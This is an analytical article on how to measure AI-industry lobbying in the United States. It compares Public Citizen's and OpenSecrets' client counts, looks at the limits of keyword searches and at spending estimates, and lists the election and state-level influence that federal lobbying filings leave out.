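Public Citizen's count is the best check on OpenSecrets' figures, because it covers the same years with a different search. Tanglis and O'Grady used the House's copies of the filings, while OpenSecrets uses the Senate's. Registrants report to both chambers, so that choice should make little difference. The search terms matter more. Tanglis and O'Grady counted a filing if it mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles and systems, data centres, or a few other terms such as "facial recognition". They also merged some related companies, which lowers their count slightly.

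| Year | AI clients, Public Citizen | AI clients, OpenSecrets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315 | About 148 | 167 |
| 2022 | 304 | About 159 | 145 |
| 2023 | 594 | 458 | 136 |
| 2024 | 821 | 648 | 173 |
| 2025 | 1,024 | 774 | 250 |

In 2025, Public Citizen found 32% more clients than OpenSecrets. But from 2023 to 2025 Public Citizen's count rose 72% and OpenSecrets' rose 69%, so the recent trend doesn't seem to depend on either group's choice of search terms. A change in how lobbyists write their reports would affect both counts, though, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

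### The gap before 2023

The two groups disagree much more about growth in 2023 itself. Public Citizen's count of AI clients rose 95% that year, while OpenSecrets' rose about 190%. Yet the difference between the counts stayed between 136 and 173 clients from 2020 to 2024. The most likely explanation is that only Public Citizen counted a fairly stable group of around 150 organisations that lobbied on subjects such as self-driving cars without mentioning AI. They would have made up almost half of its 2022 total but less than a quarter of its 2023 total, so its percentage growth was lower.

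Data centres don't explain the gap. An earlier Public Citizen report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), left them out and still found 272 clients for 2022 and 566 for 2023, both more than 100 above OpenSecrets' figures. The report's search terms included "autonomous" and "facial recognition", which probably account for much of the difference.

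Data centres may explain more of the gap in 2025, when it widened to 250 and the number of lobbyists who named data centres in filings rose from 153 to 406. But 90% of Public Citizen's AI lobbyists that year matched the search because they mentioned AI itself, so the extra terms may not account for the whole gap. The two groups may also differ in how they match client names and remove false matches.

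### Missed and false matches

Keyword searches miss lobbyists who describe their work vaguely. Tanglis and O'Grady think some filers who wrote "energy infrastructure" were lobbying on data centres, but they left the phrase out of their search because it covers so much else.

Bill titles cause a similar problem. *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026) reported that more than 200 organisations lobbied on data centres in the second quarter of 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. About three dozen of them listed the Ratepayer Protection Act, whose title mentions neither AI nor data centres. The Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act does mention data centres in its title, but a search for that term would miss a filing that gave only the short name, "GRID Act".

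A search for AI lobbying can miss even work done for the leading AI chipmaker. One of Nvidia's outside lobbying firms described its issues as "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025).

Such gaps affect a count of clients less than a count of filings, because a client needs only one matching filing in a year to be counted. Public Citizen's count still includes Nvidia because the company's other reports matched. The search is more likely to miss small organisations with one narrow interest, such as an electric cooperative worried about power prices. A lobbyist for cooperatives and municipal utilities told Cama that almost all her clients were lobbying on data centres.

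A longer list of terms would catch some of these organisations but also produce more false matches. "Autonomous" could match a filing about an autonomous region abroad, and Cheng and Tanglis had to remove false matches from their data. OpenSecrets' two terms are easier for outsiders to check. If a simple search misses about the same share of organisations every year, the count will be too low but its growth rate will be about right. That assumption is weakest when the vocabulary is changing, as it is now because so much of the argument over AI is about electricity.

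### Passing mentions and new labels

A passing mention of AI counts as much as a full campaign, even when lobbyists are counted instead of clients. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than any other organisation in Public Citizen's data, but those lobbyists also lobbied on other subjects. Intuit, which makes tax software, had more AI lobbyists than Google (51 against 45), and Walmart and Nvidia each had 28.

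OpenSecrets' count of AI clients measures how widely the subject has spread, so even a passing mention of AI is worth counting. Some lobbyists think the category no longer means much. "There is no such thing as an AI client," Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, because every client now has AI in its business. The count would be useless if every client mentioned AI in its lobbying reports, but the 774 that OpenSecrets counted were only about 5% of the organisations that lobbied in 2025, so it still separates those that raise AI from those that don't.

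Lobbyists also have a commercial reason to put AI in their reports. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that people who already lobbied on tech policy had probably "rebranded" themselves as AI lobbyists. If a carmaker wrote "autonomous vehicles" in 2022 and "AI in autonomous vehicles" in 2023, OpenSecrets' search would count it as a new AI client even if its lobbying hadn't changed.

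Comparing the two counts partly tests this. Public Citizen's search would have found that carmaker in both years. If such relabelling had caused most of the 2023 surge, Public Citizen's count would have risen by far fewer clients than OpenSecrets'. It rose by 290, and OpenSecrets' rose by about 299, so relabelled work on self-driving cars or facial recognition explains little of the surge. The comparison can't detect relabelling of work that neither search would have caught before, such as lobbying on data privacy.

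Many AI lobbyists appear to have added AI to an existing job. From 2022 to 2025, Public Citizen's count of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, while OpenSecrets' count of all federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036. Lobbyists may have started describing the same work as AI, or their work may have changed. Greta Joynes, who chairs the technology practice at the law and lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, told Bloomberg Government that she now discusses AI every day and had not been discussing it two years earlier.

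### Clients, lobbyists or relationships?

Public Citizen also counts **lobbyist-client relationships**, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Its three measures grew at different rates.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Growth | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI clients | 304 | 1,024 | 237% | A client goes from two lobbyists to 20 |
| AI lobbyists | 1,332 | 3,570 | 168% | A lobbyist goes from five AI clients to ten |
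| Lobbyist-client relationships | 1,672 | 6,110 | 265% | A lobbyist goes from one hour on AI to full-time work on it |

Tanglis and O'Grady prefer to count relationships because this captures the first two changes. But a client can raise the number by listing more of its staff on a report. The average client had 5.5 AI lobbyists in 2022 and 6.0 in 2025, so most of the growth in relationships came from additional clients. A client count such as OpenSecrets' therefore captures most of the same increase.

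Public Citizen uses "lobbyists" for both people and relationships, which makes the two measures easy to confuse. Its 2024 report said that organisations had sent more than 3,400 lobbyists to work on AI in 2023, but this was a count of relationships, and the number of people was 2,136. Its 2026 report's headline figure, more than 3,500 lobbyists in 2025, is a count of people. According to the 2026 report, the number of people rose by 62%, from 2,210 in 2023 to 3,570 in 2025, but a reader who compared the two headlines would think that AI lobbying had barely grown.

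### Why is there no reliable figure for spending on AI?

A quarterly report gives a single dollar amount, which can cover very different amounts of AI work. In an invented example, two companies each pay the same lobbying firm $120,000 for a quarter. The firm spends 10% of its time for the first company on AI and 90% for the second, with the rest going to tax and trade. Both reports mention all three subjects and give the same total, so readers cannot tell that the AI work was worth $12,000 in one case and $108,000 in the other.

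According to Cheng and Tanglis, OpenSecrets found that organisations that lobbied on AI spent $957 million on lobbying of all kinds in 2023. This total is far too high as a figure for AI lobbying, since it includes the full lobbying budgets of organisations that mentioned AI only once.

#### Fees paid to outside firms

Bloomberg Government has a much lower figure, almost $130 million for 2025. Its analysts search for 33 keywords, including "big data" and "smart glasses", and add up the income that lobbying firms report on matching filings. They don't divide a fee between issues, so they would count all $240,000 in the invented example, twice what the AI work was worth. They warn readers that some of the money may have paid for other work.

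They also leave out reports from organisations with in-house lobbyists, which lowers the total and has a large effect for big companies. The table compares what three companies paid outside firms for AI-related lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 with their total spending on federal lobbying. The Anthropic and OpenAI totals come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the other figures come from Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026).

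| Company | Outside firms | All federal lobbying | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $772,000 | $2.4m | 32% |
| Anthropic | $490,000 | $1.6m | 31% |
| OpenAI | $330,000 | $1.0m | 33% |

Bloomberg Government's method therefore misses about two-thirds of what these companies spent. But there is a good reason to leave out in-house reports, because including them would bring in the full budgets of groups like the Chamber of Commerce and count some fees twice. The $130 million is a reasonable measure of what lobbying firms earned from clients whose reports mention AI or related technology. Nobody knows whether it is above or below the true amount spent on AI lobbying.

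Comparing Bloomberg Government's figures over time is also risky. In March 2026 it described the $37.2 million that firms earned in the fourth quarter of 2025 as a record. In June, Oprysko reported its figure for the first quarter of 2026 as more than $53 million, up 36% on a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is higher than the supposed record. Bloomberg Government may have changed its search or revised its data, but Oprysko mentions neither. Some of the apparent 42% rise from $37.2 million to $53 million in three months may come from such a change. OpenSecrets' search is cruder, but it is more useful for measuring growth if its terms stay the same.

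#### Totals for chosen companies

Another approach is to choose companies instead of keywords. POGO added up all federal lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The total was about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the previous quarter and nearly 60% from a year earlier. This method avoids guessing how to divide fees, and it uses the dollar amounts, which GAO's audit found to be the best-documented entries. The total includes any lobbying the companies did on other subjects, but this matters little for OpenAI and Anthropic because AI is their main business.

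The bigger problem is that the total leaves out some companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter. Adding Meta would bring the total to $13.4 million, but Meta would have spent some of its money on lobbying about its social networks. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers 11 technology companies and their trade associations, and puts their spending at $20 million for the first quarter of 2026. Such totals depend mostly on which companies the researcher includes.

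These lists also leave out the AI companies' opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection against AI developers, paid lobbying firms more than $1 million in 2025. POGO's total can show whether three important companies are spending more, but it is a poor estimate of total AI lobbying.

### What can't the filings show?

Even a better search wouldn't show which side a client is on. Record labels and AI developers both count as AI clients, and AI companies themselves disagree. POGO notes that some of them favour more oversight. Bria AI, an Israeli AI company, has endorsed a Senate bill that would let people sue AI companies over harm their systems cause.

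This weakens one of the main conclusions of Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation. Tanglis and O'Grady found that corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of lobbyist-client relationships on AI in 2025, and they argue that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled federal regulation". The 82% is good evidence that business has far more lobbyists on AI than unions, universities and advocacy groups do. But it doesn't show how many of those businesses oppose regulation, or that their lobbying is why Congress hasn't acted.

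The filings also omit a lot of paid advice. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for its AI messaging strategy, but the firm has not registered to lobby for it, so the fees don't appear in any report. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) lists strategic guidance from former lawmakers, public relations, polling and paid influencers among the services largely exempt from disclosure.

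Estimates of how much lobbying spending goes unreported are rough. The Nation's *Where Have All the Lobbyists Gone?* cites the lobbying researcher Lee Drutman's view that real spending is at least twice the official figure, but that estimate covers lobbying in general and predates the AI boom.

In *Which bills are lobbied?*, Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020) tried to detect missing reports with a text classifier. They trained it on OpenSecrets' data to distinguish bills that lobbyists had reported working on from other bills. It marked many of the other bills as probably lobbied too, but the best versions were right about 78% of the time, so many of those bills could have been marked in error. A bill can also resemble lobbied bills without anyone having lobbied on it.

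The numbers also leave out state lobbying, except for amounts that some filers include under the tax-law accounting methods. This is a serious omission because states have moved faster than Congress on AI. In July 2026, for example, New York became the first state to pause construction of large data centres.

Some work on federal energy policy also falls outside the Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM consults interested parties before it changes its rules, and a consulting firm run by a former FERC chairman represents the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, in those talks. Tanglis and O'Grady say such work won't show up in lobbying data. The data can include direct lobbying on federal action, and Cama found more than 20 organisations that reported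 lobbying on FERC's proposals and other executive branch plans for data centres.

The AI industry's election spending is larger than any of the company lobbying totals above. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, though the two figures cover different spenders and periods. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, say the election spending reflects the industry's political divisions.

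Lobbying counts were never meant to measure all political influence, and they leave out election spending. That omission wouldn't distort the trend if election spending were steady, but the AI industry began spending heavily on elections only in late 2024, according to Campaign Legal Center. Even an accurate lobbying count would therefore understate how much the industry's political activity has grown since then.
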